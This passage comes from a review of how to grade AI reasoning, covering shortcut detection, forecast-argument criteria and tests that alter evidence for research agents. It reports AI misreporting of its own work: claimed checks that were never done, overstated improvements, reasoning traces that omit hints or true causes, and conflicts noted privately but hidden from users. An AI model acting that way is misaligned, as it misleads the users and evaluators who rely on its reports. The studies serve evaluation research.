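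Measured against the experts' labels, the panel caught 61% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the other solutions. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* concludes that its rates are lower bounds, but this holds only where shortcuts are common. If the panel made errors at these rates everywhere, a flag rate of 37.4% would imply a true rate of about 46%, but a flag rate of 28.3% would imply about 26%. The panel must make fewer false flags on easy problems, since it flagged only 2.2% of them. A separate correction in the study, based on an earlier judge's errors, raised the estimates in all three subjects. The increase with difficulty is therefore much better supported than the exact rates.

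### Is a verified search poor reasoning?

The study's main mathematics example gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to produce it. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested which odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 were prime. It then multiplied sets of candidates until one gave the right product. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* counts this as a shortcut on all three questions and says the search verifies only that the candidates match the product.

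In this case, though, six primes with the right product must be the answer, because every whole number greater than 1 can be written as a product of primes in only one way. If the model really did the primality tests and the multiplication, its reasoning was sound, even though it did not show the number theory that the problem was meant to test.

An evaluator can tell a sound search from a guess by asking whether a wrong answer could have passed the same check. No wrong set of primes could have passed, but another compound that was 81% metal would have passed the thallium check. In a third case, a model was given the sequence 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and guessed a formula based on the golden ratio. Many other formulas fit those six numbers, so the fit was weak evidence for the formula.

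The model must also have actually done the check it reports. One model claimed to have shown by exhaustive testing that a number was prime, but the number equals 23² × 1867. An AI judge accepted the claim, while the human expert found the mistake by doing the arithmetic.

A benchmark designer may still have good reason to reject a sound search, because the score is meant to predict how a model will do on problems where searching is impossible. The study tested this by telling three models not to use shortcuts and letting them decline to answer. Under the strictest instruction, the shortcut rate fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the problems. Derivation-adjusted accuracy also fell, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Without shortcuts, the models mostly gave up instead of finding a proper derivation.

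An evaluator should judge separately whether the working establishes the answer and whether it uses the intended skill. Research problems usually have no intended method, so only the first judgment applies.

### How well automatic checks work

Gull and colleagues tested several automatic checks while developing EngTrace, their engineering benchmark. Fifteen experts labelled 300 solutions step by step, with three assigned to each solution. The experts agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.78 for individual steps and 0.97 for final answers, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

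The simplest checks look for known values. The automatic check of the final answer agreed with the experts' verdict on 93% of the solutions. A program that searched for the correct intermediate quantities had an F1 score of 0.926, which rose to 0.958 when an AI judge ruled on the quantities the program could not find. F1 combines the share of a checker's positive verdicts that are right with the share of real cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

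Checking a derivation for expected quantities can miss good reasoning. One problem asks how fast a fluid is rotating at a certain point. The reference solution calculates two slopes there, 2.6 and −1.3, and subtracts the second from the first to get 3.9. A model simplified the algebra first and calculated 3 × 1.3 = 3.9 directly. Its method was valid, but it received credit for only one of the three expected quantities.

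Another check uses a program to redo the arithmetic in a solution. For example, if a solution gives 0.92979^(2/3) as 0.95300, the program computes 0.95263 and flags the step. Its flags are usually right, but it misses many flawed steps. Even when an AI judge read all the steps that the program had not flagged, the two together found only 36% of the flawed steps in solutions with right answers. Only seven of the AI judge's 15 flags in those solutions were correct.

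Misstated rules are the hardest flaws to catch. Gull and colleagues took 60 clean solutions and changed the wording of a rule or formula in each, leaving all the numbers correct. The arithmetic and value checks caught none of these errors, and the best of four AI judges caught about a third. In the password puzzle, redoing the arithmetic could reveal the sign that Solution 2 dropped in the power, but not the wrong sign in its formula, because the formula contains no calculation to redo.

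Guo and colleagues tried to improve AI judges by having them examine one step at a time, with a list of common faults such as circular reasoning and generalising from a few examples. They measured how well the judges identified flawed solutions in MathOlympiadEval, using F1 as a percentage:

| How the judge worked | QwQ-32B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Whole solution | 52.9 | 75.9 |
| One step at a time | 57.6 | 73.7 |
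| Whole solution, with the list of faults | 66.7 | 82.8 |
| One step at a time, with the list | 74.3 | 83.4 |

The list helped both models more than dividing the derivation into steps did, and for Gemini it accounted for nearly all of the gain. This may be because the list closely follows the human annotators' categories. It classes an unproved generalisation as a flaw, a point on which graders otherwise differ.

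The scores also look better than they are because flawed solutions are common in this set. On the 146 problems with a final answer, about 60% of the solutions were flawed, so a program that rejected every solution would score an F1 of about 75%. The comparison is rough because the full set also includes proofs, but Gemini's 75.9% without the list may be little better than rejecting everything. Anyone choosing an automatic checker should also ask how many sound solutions it rejects.

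## Judging arguments from incomplete evidence

A grader can check the arithmetic in System A's forecast but cannot prove that the diabetes drug has a 73% chance of working. That number depends on estimates, such as how often a useless drug does well in a pilot trial, and another careful forecaster might use different ones and get 60%. The grader therefore has to judge how well the evidence supports the conclusion and the stated confidence in it.

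### Six criteria

Six criteria cover most of what goes wrong in arguments like this:

| Criterion | Poor sentence | Good sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates | "The pilot trial went well, so the drug will work." | "One in four drugs at this stage succeeds, and the good pilot trial raises that to 73%." |
| Rival explanations | "Blood sugar fell, which shows that the drug works." | "Only the patients on the drug saw a dietitian, which could explain the fall by itself." |
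| Independence of sources | "A trial, a press release and two news articles all report a benefit." | "The press release and the articles all describe the same trial, so I count them once." |
| Search for contrary evidence | "I found a trial that supports the drug." | "I also searched the registry for failed trials and found a note that blood sugar rose again after six months." |
| Fit between argument and confidence | "The only evidence is one small trial, so I am 97% sure." | "The only evidence is one small trial, so I would not go above 75%." |
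| What would change the conclusion | "I will update if new information appears." | "If the interim results show no difference from the placebo, I will go below 30%." |

Most of these correspond to a part of Bayes' rule. The base rate gives the odds before the evidence, and for System A those odds were 1 to 3. A system that ignores the base rate and starts from even odds would reach 89% after the same pilot trial.

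Rival explanations affect the likelihood ratio. System A's calculation used 10% as the share of useless drugs that do well in a pilot trial. If the patients on the drug saw a dietitian and the other patients didn't, perhaps 40% of useless drugs would do well. The likelihood ratio would then fall from 8 to 2, and the probability that the drug works would fall to 40%.

A one-sided search weakens the evidence in a similar way. Suppose the manufacturer ran five pilot trials and System A reports only that one of them went well. Even if the drug is useless, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the five trials would go well by luck. The likelihood ratio is then about 2.4, which gives a 45% probability that the drug works.

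To judge whether a forecast's confidence fits its argument, a grader can cover the stated probability, write down the range the argument seems to support, and compare the two. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which used an AI judge to grade language models' forecasts, suggests that this part of the work separates strong models from weak ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got nearly the same marks for choosing sources and extracting evidence, but on a scale with a maximum of 4, GPT-5 scored 0.95 points higher for combining the evidence into an argument and 0.30 higher for making the forecast match the argument.

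A statement of what would change the conclusion is useful only if it is specific. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) asked AI agents to work out which of 20 mechanisms a chemical reaction followed, using up to five simulated experiments. Two AI judges scored the agents' reasoning from 0 to 2, and a prediction got full marks only if it named an observable result specific to a particular mechanism. Weaker agents could often say which mechanisms were still plausible, but they were less reliable at making specific predictions and designing experiments to test them. Annotations by two researchers with chemistry expertise supported the judges' scores for predictions, but supported the scores for experiment design less consistently.

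Marks out of five may be too coarse for comparing good answers. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models evidence from scientific papers, accident reports and similar documents, with the conclusions removed, and asked for hypotheses worth investigating. When an AI judge marked the answers from 1 to 5, the models' scores differed by less than one point. The judge separated the models more clearly when it compared two answers at a time, in both orders to cancel any preference for the one it read first.

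An argument built on System B's misread table could meet all six criteria, because none of them covers whether the facts are right. The grader should therefore check the quoted figures first.

### Sixty patterns in 55,463 forecasts

In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a large test of whether people who argue well also predict well. The study used 55,463 forecasts with written reasons from a geopolitical tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. One tournament question was whether six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 2014. Half of the written reasons were 35 words or shorter.

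The researchers described sixty reasoning patterns and recorded in advance whether they expected each one to be associated with higher accuracy, lower accuracy or neither. For example, they expected forecasts to be more accurate when the forecaster derived a base rate from past cases, and less accurate when the forecaster relied on gut feeling. GPT-4o then scored the reasons given for every forecast 0, 1 or 2 on each pattern, for less than one cent per forecast.

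Karvetski and colleagues dropped ten patterns that rarely appeared and combined the others into a single score. They used LASSO, a statistical method that weights each pattern by how much it helps predict accuracy and gives many patterns no weight. They fitted the weights on one part of the data and tested them on another. To account for question difficulty, they compared each forecast's Brier score with that of the median of up to 11 earlier forecasts on the same question.

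The table shows how strongly the combined score and its competitors correlated with accuracy, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

| | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern score, all forecasts | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Older text-analysis software, all forecasts | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Pattern score, forecasts that people had rated | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Human ratings, same forecasts | 0.07 | 0.40 |
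| Pattern score, separate study from 2025 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Human ratings, same 2025 study | 0.19 | 0.33 |

A correlation of 0.19 is weak. If accuracy and scores roughly follow bell curves, the higher-scoring of two random forecasts will be the more accurate one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At the correlation of 0.51 for forecasters, the higher-scoring of two forecasters will be the more accurate one about 67% of the time. The correlation is higher for forecasters in large part because each of them answered ten or more questions, over which luck partly averages out.

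A forecaster's track record, if there is one, predicts their accuracy over a season better than the pattern score does. When Karvetski and colleagues compared successive seasons, accuracy in the current season had a correlation of 0.70 with accuracy in the previous season and 0.55 with the pattern score. For single forecasts, the pattern score did slightly better than the track record (0.16 against 0.13), and it also works for someone who has never made a forecast before.

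The weights support some of the six criteria more than others. Fit between argument and confidence had the largest positive weight for single forecasts and for forecasters. Citing only confirming evidence and oversimplifying the situation had negative weights. Statistical reasoning, which includes the use of base rates, had almost no weight of its own, although ignoring past cases counted against forecasters. Stating what would change the forecast had no weight. None of the sixty patterns covers double-counting, so the study provides no evidence on independence of sources. A pattern with a low weight may still be useful, because LASSO may assign its weight to another pattern that often appears with it.

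The score also doesn't define sound reasoning. For instance, agreeing with a teammate had a positive weight, which may help predict who is right but doesn't make an argument any better.

### Length bias in human ratings

Other forecasters had rated 5,190 of the written reasons for usefulness, based on the tournament's checklist of good practice. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with 0.23 for the pattern score. Raters tended to favor longer reasons, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. The square root of the word count had a correlation of 0.62 with the ratings and −0.03 with accuracy.

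The comparison was unfair to the raters in that they saw only the written reasons, while GPT-4o also saw the probability. The raters therefore could not tell whether the argument fitted the forecast, and this fit was the pattern with the largest positive weight.

People did better in the 2025 study, which had 42,809 rated reasons from different forecasters. Their helpfulness ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the pattern score did, but were worse at predicting who was a good forecaster. Longer reasons again tended to get higher ratings, and length correlated more strongly with the ratings (0.53) than any of the sixty patterns did. An evaluator who relies on human raters can limit this bias by setting a maximum length for the arguments.

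GPT-4o may have learned in training how the tournament questions from 2011 to 2015 turned out, and could have given better scores to arguments for forecasts that came true. It could not have known the answers in the 2025 study, because its training data ended in October 2023 and the questions were settled in summer 2025. The pattern score's correlations were only slightly lower in that study, so knowledge of the outcomes is unlikely to explain most of the result.

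### Why poor forecasts are easier to spot

Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by pattern score. Accuracy improved by 0.09 on the Brier scale from the lowest group to the third lowest, but by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. The results for forecasters were similar, although their accuracy kept rising more noticeably towards the top.

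The Brier score's formula probably explains part of this. On average, an error in a forecast's probability adds the square of that error to the penalty. Giving 95% to events that happen 70% of the time adds 0.0625 per forecast, 25 times the 0.0025 added by giving them 75%. Extreme confidence is often easy to see in writing, and it had the largest negative weight for single forecasts. The differences between good forecasters are smaller, and luck hides them more easily.

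Readers can spot bad reasoning in a short text more easily than excellent reasoning. "I just feel the talks will fail" is clearly a poor argument. But two people can write equally careful paragraphs about North Korea even if one knows far more about the country or is better at weighing the same facts.

The pattern score is therefore most useful for screening. A low score is a good reason to look again at a forecast, but the score is little help in choosing among forecasts that all scored well. When Karvetski and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring forecasts on each question, the median forecast hardly improved. They point out that a few very bad forecasts have little effect on a median anyway.

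### What the correlations do not prove

Good forecasters may simply write in a certain way, so the correlations do not show that using these patterns makes anyone more accurate. A randomised experiment in the tournament, which gave some forecasters training in probability, helps to test this. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 trained newcomers with 199 untrained ones. After allowing for length, the trained group scored higher on five patterns, including statistical reasoning and reliance on facts. Their accuracy relative to other forecasters was almost identical, at −0.12 with training and −0.13 without. A modest benefit could have gone undetected in groups this small, but the training clearly affected people's arguments more than their accuracy.

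The study also cannot show that the forecasters' written reasons were their real ones, a problem the next section discusses for AI systems. The forecasters were people writing about politics, so the weights might be different for questions about medicine or for AI systems, which can produce a polished paragraph for almost any conclusion.

### How AI agents treat their own evidence

An AI research agent leaves a much longer record than a forecaster's 35 words, because the record includes its experiments and their results. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents based on three models more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight areas. Some tasks, such as setting up a molecular simulation, were mostly procedural. Others, such as identifying a molecule from its spectra, required the agent to form and test hypotheses.

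For 626 of these runs, an AI annotator labelled steps in the reasoning trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements or commitments to an answer. It then marked links between the steps, such as a result contradicting a hypothesis or the agent updating one hypothesis to another. Agents ignored evidence in 68% of the traces and left a hypothesis untested in 53%. They revised a belief because of a refutation in 26%, and ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in only 7%.

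In one trace, the agent suspected that a compound was an isopropyl ester and simulated the ester's spectrum. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had a signal from three. The agent wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but then submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, reasoning that simulations can contain errors.

The 68% figure makes agents look more careless than they may have been. Every tool output counts as evidence, even a list of files, and one unused output is enough to put a trace in this group. If an agent had a 95% chance of using each of 20 outputs, its trace would still have a 64% chance of being in the group. The rate was highest, at 82%, on the procedural tasks, where ignoring an output is often harmless. It was also higher for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best-performing model (81%), than for GPT-OSS-120B (35%). Claude tended to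 make more tool calls, so it had more outputs to leave unused.

The 26% figure has a similar weakness, because it is a share of all traces, including those in which nothing refuted the agent's hypothesis. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by counting only the cases in which evidence contradicted one of an agent's research ideas. In an average of 43% of these cases, GPT-5.6 repaired the idea or explained why it had failed. GLM-5.2 did so in 67%. These are newer models working on different tasks, so the figures can't show how much agents have improved.

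The models that Ríos-García and colleagues tested are now old, with GPT-4o dating from 2024 and the other two from 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotated all the traces, including its own. Three experts reviewed 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of its labels and links, slightly more often than they agreed with one another (92.6%). But these figures appear to cover only the labels and links that the annotator made. If it missed a link, evidence that the agent had used would look ignored.

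The results for individual models are also inconsistent. A table in the appendix shows refutation-driven revision in 41% of traces for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 21% for GPT-4o, while the text of the same appendix gives 4% and 1%. The study is good evidence that these agents often failed to follow up on what they found, but its exact percentages are uncertain.

### Do the criteria reward the look of good reasoning?

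The main objection to criteria like these is that a language model can satisfy them without reasoning well. Its training data includes many arguments that mention base rates and consider other explanations, so it can add similar sentences to a conclusion it reached in some other way.

Several findings support this objection. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), human and AI panels estimated risks and explained their estimates, and an AI judge checked the explanations for 11 reasoning patterns. The GPT panel wrote about three times as much as the human panel and used every pattern more often. But after accounting for the panel and the task, the patterns explained only about 2% more of the variation. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that reasoning that only seems good can mislead even strong AI judges, although they sometimes use the reasoning to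 find real errors.

In the comparison by Zhong and colleagues, an AI judge ranked three models above a reference set of hypotheses drawn from the experts' finished documents. The models' ideas may have been better or just better presented, and a ranking based on the judge's preferences cannot show which.

The best reply is to test the criteria against the outcomes of many forecasts. A criterion that rewards only appearance should not predict accuracy. Length failed this test for single forecasts, but the pattern score passed it in the tournament and on the 2025 questions. An evaluator could run the same test on an AI system by having a judge score its arguments on questions that will soon have answers. With a two-sided 5% test, about 215 independent forecasts would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.19, and about 1,600 would be needed for a correlation of 0.07. The evaluator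 could then apply the criteria that passed to questions that take longer to answer, such as the diabetes trial, though with less confidence if the subject is very different.

This reply supports the criteria only on average, so it can't show that a particular argument is as good as it looks. The correlation may also disappear once developers train a system to score well on the criteria, as a later section discusses.

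An evaluator can check a single argument by comparing its claims with the record of what the AI did. Shi and colleagues give an agent no credit for a statement unless it carried out an action that tested it. Only 16% to 29% of the improvements that agents claimed were real, according to the logs. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol that makes such checks easier by requiring an agent to tie every change of belief to a specific piece of evidence. In the diabetes forecast, if System A writes that it searched the registry for failed trials, the grader can look for that search in its log and run it again to see what it returns.

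## Changing the evidence to see whether the conclusion changes

Suppose the log shows that System A found the pilot trial, read the table correctly and calculated a 73% chance that the diabetes drug works. The grader still doesn't know whether the answer came from the pilot trial. System A may have learned the figure from a news story in its training data and then written a calculation that led to it. The grader can find out more by changing the pilot trial and running the system again.

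### Why one run cannot settle the question

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, prove that no grader can settle this from a single run. They imagine a second system, System E, that makes the same searches and writes the same trace and answer as System A whenever it sees the real pilot trial. If the pilot trial had failed, System A would have answered 7%. With no pilot trial, it would have answered 25%, the success rate of earlier drugs. System E would have answered 73% in both cases.

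The two runs on the real data are identical, so a grader who sees only those runs must give them the same grade, even though only System A's answer depends on the evidence.

The proof rules out certainty, but a single run can still be informative, because a grader may have good reason to think that a particular model rarely behaves like System E, which writes a detailed analysis that has no effect on its answer. The proof also applies to altered data, because two systems could behave identically on every version an evaluator tries and differ on the next one. Testing more versions makes it harder, but not impossible, for a system like E to pass.

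### What a reasoning trace can leave out

Models sometimes write reasoning that did not produce their answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for this by asking 15 models pairs of opposite questions. In one pair, the first question was whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and the second was whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first, citing India's location in the Northern Hemisphere, and no to the second, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and 126 of 200 at the second.

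GPT-4o-mini met a strict definition of this inconsistency on 13% of 4,834 pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking met it on 0.04%. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that a change of wording may lead a model to recall different facts, so the contradictions do not prove that the model chose an answer first and found reasons later.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews other evidence. When a prompt contained a suggested answer, two models from early 2025 often didn't mention it: Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another experiment, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model partly used a shortcut resembling a lookup table, but when asked, it described the school method of carrying digits.

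A trace that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sampled many traces for each question. For one type of hint and one small model, the chance of getting at least one faithful trace rose to nearly 90% with 16 samples. Extra samples hardly helped with two other types of hint.

Even a complete trace doesn't show which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small models from each point in their solutions to mathematics problems and measured how often they reached the same final answer. In one solution, two self-checks looked almost alike, but one made no difference, while the other uncovered a sign error and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. AI judges that read the traces picked out the important steps better than a simple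 baseline, but fell far short of the best possible score. Training a judge for the task helped much more when the final answer was wrong than when it was right.

A model's answer is more likely to depend on its written reasoning when the problem is hard. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a small model, Gemma-2-9B, had answered correctly, planted a mistake in one written step and made the model continue from there. The final answer became wrong in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics and in 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning problems. The kinds of mistake differed between the two sets, but when they were similar, the rate on school mathematics was still only 6.5%.

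Changing the input can reveal a cause that the trace omits. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked a small Qwen model to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and the reason given in its trace was that the show was a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses, so its position mattered much more than its fame.

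### Intact, withdrawn and reversed evidence

Zhang and Li applied the same idea to AI agents that analyse single-cell data, which records how active each gene is in thousands of individual cells. For each question, they chose a statistic in advance that determines which answer the data support. They then made three new versions of the data files:

- **Intact:** They shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the labels that identify cells and donors, so the data still support the original answer.
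- **Withdrawn:** They removed the evidence for the original answer, so the data no longer decide the question.
- **Reversed:** They edited the data to support a different answer.

Zhang and Li recalculated the statistic on every version to confirm that each edit had worked. They also had to keep the agents from detecting the edits in other ways. During development, one agent discovered a swap from an old file name stored inside a compressed file, so they passed every file, including the originals, through the same program to remove such clues.

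One question asks which of four genes identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The correct answer is PECAM1. The statistic is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells, and the supported answer is the gene with the largest difference. In the withdrawn version, Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1. In the reversed version, they swapped PECAM1's values with those of PAX7, another option, so the data supported PAX7.

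Their main measure, evidence-grounded accuracy, is the share of runs that meet three conditions:

1. The agent gives the correct answer on the original data.
2. When the evidence is withdrawn, it changes its answer or reports that the data do not support one.
3. When the evidence is reversed, it gives the newly supported answer.

Each agent ran separately on every version, and Zhang and Li matched up the results:

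| Agents | Original data | PECAM1 deleted | PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped | Likely route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (3 runs) | PECAM1 | PECAM1, with a warning that the data do not support it | PAX7 | Data |
| GPT-5.6-Terra (2 runs) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PAX7 | Elimination |
| Five agents (11 runs) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | Memory |

All 16 runs were correct on the original data, but only three met the other two conditions, so evidence-grounded accuracy was 19%. In a run without PECAM1, Claude Opus 5.5 noted that the gene was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left".

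Elimination can be sound reasoning. If one of four genes must be right and the data rule out three, the fourth is the answer. Under this measure, an agent gets credit for such an answer only if it also says that the data do not support its choice. Zhang and Li tested how much the format mattered by adding an option for insufficient data. Across all their single-cell questions, the Claude agents chose that option in 57% of runs with withdrawn evidence and never on the original data. The agents therefore gave many of their answers after a withdrawal because they had to pick something.

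### Results on 18 questions

Zhang and Li tested 18 single-cell questions from a benchmark called BAISBench. The table shows the combined results for three Claude models, each of which attempted every question three times:

| Measure | Claude agents |
|---|---|
| Accuracy with the original data | 95% |
| Accuracy with no data | 83% |
| Benchmark score after the evidence was withdrawn | 77% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 61% |
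| Kept the original answer despite reversed evidence | 30% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 41% |

Chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain these results. The agents gave the same answer on the intact version as on the original data 98% of the time, the same rate at which two runs on the original data agreed.

In 35% of runs with withdrawn evidence, the agents reported that the data did not support an answer, but they still gave the original answer in 84% of those runs. An AI judge that read the runs and had the original answer key had only an 11% chance of scoring a run that followed reversed evidence above one that did not. When Zhang and Li told the judge that matching the key was not enough, that chance rose to 82%.

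To find out why agents kept their answers, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten of the questions with meaningless codes, both in the text and in the data:

| Claude agents, ten gene questions | Real names | Hidden names |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no data | 87% | 27% |
| Accuracy with the original data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

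The agents could clearly analyse the data, since hiding the names barely changed their accuracy. They had probably kept their original answers mainly because of what they knew about the genes, although the names also carry other cues. But the experiment can't show whether they were wrong to use that knowledge, because an agent without the names can't tell that a reversed dataset looks implausible.

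Zhang and Li also tried four synthetic genetics problems, where there was little to remember. The Claude agents mostly failed them, but their answers often changed correctly with the data. One problem asked for the difference in the strength of a DNA loop between patients and controls. The true value was 2.40, and Opus 5.5 estimated 1.87. After Zhang and Li swapped the two groups, the true value became −2.40 and Opus 5.5 estimated −1.87. The grader gave both answers zero because they were too far from the true values, although the agent had responded to the change exactly as it should.

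The sample is too small to rank the agents, because the 162 runs on the original data cover only 18 questions, each attempted three times by each of three models. For Opus 5.5, the 95% interval for following reversed evidence is 39% to 80%. Haiku 4.5 had the lowest accuracy but the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, at 56%. Part of its lead came from changing its answer after a withdrawal without reporting a problem. If condition 2 requires such a report, every agent's evidence-grounded accuracy is between 17% and 28%.

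The questions are also unusual. Zhang and Li could find a single deciding statistic for only 22 of BAISBench's 193 questions, and they dropped four of those because the original data did not support the official answer. The results show that high accuracy can hide a weak response to evidence, but 41% is not a good estimate for single-cell research in general, let alone science as a whole.

### When keeping a known fact is good reasoning

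A scientist who opened the reversed file might well conclude that someone had mixed up the labels. Claude Sonnet 5 did this with RHO, the gene for the light-sensitive protein in the eye's rod cells. Zhang and Li had moved the gene's activity from rods to cones, another type of cell. The agent decided that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated" and answered rods. It was right that something was wrong with the file, but it failed the test because it didn't follow the evidence.

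Bayes' rule shows when such a refusal makes sense. Suppose a biologist puts the odds at 1,000 to 1 that RHO is mainly active in rods, and that a dataset would show the opposite 1% of the time if this claim is true and 99% of the time if it is false. One contrary dataset divides the odds by 99, which leaves about 10 to 1, or a 91% chance that the textbook is right. If the biologist had instead started with odds of 4 to 1, say that one cell type outnumbers another in a diseased lung, an equally reliable contrary dataset would leave that claim with a 4% chance of being true.

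The refusal is even easier to defend when other evidence points to an error. Zhang and Li changed only the values that each statistic uses, so an agent could see that other genes still showed their usual pattern and reasonably suspect a swap. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) describes a related problem with control tests in general, which is that it can be hard to remove one thing without changing anything that depends on it.

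Zhang and Li reply that in most runs where the agent kept the original answer, it never mentioned a conflict. They also report that agents followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in cell proportions, only slightly more often (67%) than reversals overall (61%). In their view, the agents treated data as mistaken only when it contradicted the answer they expected.

The point about silence is convincing, because an agent may keep a well-established fact but should tell the user that the data contradict it. But the agents were not entirely silent, since they also had to rate how well the data supported their answers. They claimed full support in only 13% of the runs where they kept the original answer after a reversal, compared with 84% of the runs where they followed the new evidence.

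The 67% figure is weaker support. It matches the average for seven questions about how common different cell types are, but Zhang and Li acknowledge that two of these allow a second valid analysis. Without those two, the average is 80%, and the Claude agents followed the reversal in every run on four of the remaining five questions. The agents may therefore have been more willing to follow plausible data than the comparison suggests, though five questions are too few to be sure.

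The wording of the question matters too. The hamstring question is which gene "was used" to identify the cells, and editing a file does not change what the original researchers did. If the question had been which gene is most specific to endothelial cells in this file, PECAM1 would have been plainly wrong after the swap. Zhang and Li's reply therefore works best when the question is about the supplied data, or when earlier knowledge is weak and the agent ignores the conflict.

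Following the supplied evidence can also be the mistake. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, gave five leading models false documents about subjects on which the models normally answered correctly. On most question sets, the models usually adopted the false answer. Only about a third of responses mentioned that the documents conflicted with the model's usual answer, and the models that did so were much more likely to keep the correct answer. Gemini and two open-weight models often noted the conflict in their reasoning traces but left it out of their explanation to the user.

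A fairer test records what the agent believes before it sees the evidence. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) does this in a life-science benchmark and counts a case only if the evidence conflicts with the agent's stated expectation. Agents earn credit for acknowledging the conflict and for proposing experiments that could tell a real effect from an error. Other tasks include sound datasets, so an agent that dismisses every dataset as faulty loses marks.

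### Correct results with wrong explanations

An evaluator can also test whether the agent's explanation holds under different conditions, without changing the data. Eulig (2026), in *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, did this in a particle-physics simulation. AI agents had to find a way to tell muons from electrons using the arrival times of light at a single detector in ice. The study covers 28 attempts, called episodes: 20 by Claude Opus 4.6 and eight by two Gemini 2.5 models.

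Eulig judged three things separately:

| | What Eulig checked |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Does the agent's method reproduce its claimed result on its own data? |
| Mechanism | Is its explanation correct under all the conditions it claims to cover? |
| Honesty | Does it admit limits and change its mind when its data contradict a belief? |

One reliable method is to measure the share of light that arrives within a nanosecond of the first photon. This share is larger for muons. A less reliable method is to measure the spread of arrival times, which works at 20 metres from the particle's path but fails at 10 metres.

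In episode 19, the instructions falsely stated that electrons have the larger share of early light. Claude's data showed the opposite, and Claude rejected the claim, as did all five agents given these instructions. Claude then chose the spread of arrival times as its best method, explaining that the geometry of a muon's track spreads its light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds. But in its own table, the spread at 10 metres was 6.73 nanoseconds for muons and 6.52 for electrons, almost a tie. The method did separate the particles at 20 and 25 metres, so the episode passed on outcome. Claude had also corrected a false belief, but its explanation was wrong.

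Eulig found correct results with wrong explanations in four of the 20 Claude episodes and three of the eight Gemini episodes. The figures that contradicted the explanation were often in the agent's own results table. Labelled traces had already shown agents ignoring their own evidence.

Three of the Claude cases are more debatable. These agents defined "early" light by a share of each event's total duration instead of a fixed time. At 10 metres, this gave electrons the higher value, 0.92 against 0.69, and the agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper burst of early light. The electron value was high because electron events had about eight times as many photons, and a few late ones stretched the total duration, so most of the light counted as early. A one-nanosecond window reversed the result, but no agent calculated it. The reasoning in Episode 19 is clearly careless, whereas these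 three agents missed a calculation that nobody had suggested, and they correctly reported that their method became weaker with distance.

Eulig proposes a simple check in which the evaluator uses the agent's explanation to predict the result under a condition that the agent did not use to support it, then looks at the existing data or runs the simulation again. In episode 19, the explanation predicts a clear difference at 10 metres, but there is none. This check caught four of the seven faulty explanations. An evaluator could catch the other three only by comparing the agents' method with the reliable method, which would not be available in a real search for something new.

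Eulig designed both checks after classifying the episodes, so catching all seven does not show how well they would work on new cases. One person did the classifying, and all the episodes used the same simulation. The study therefore shows that this failure happens but does not measure how common it is. A wrong explanation can also pass if it predicts correctly under every condition the evaluator tries.

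## Testing stated confidence and changes of mind

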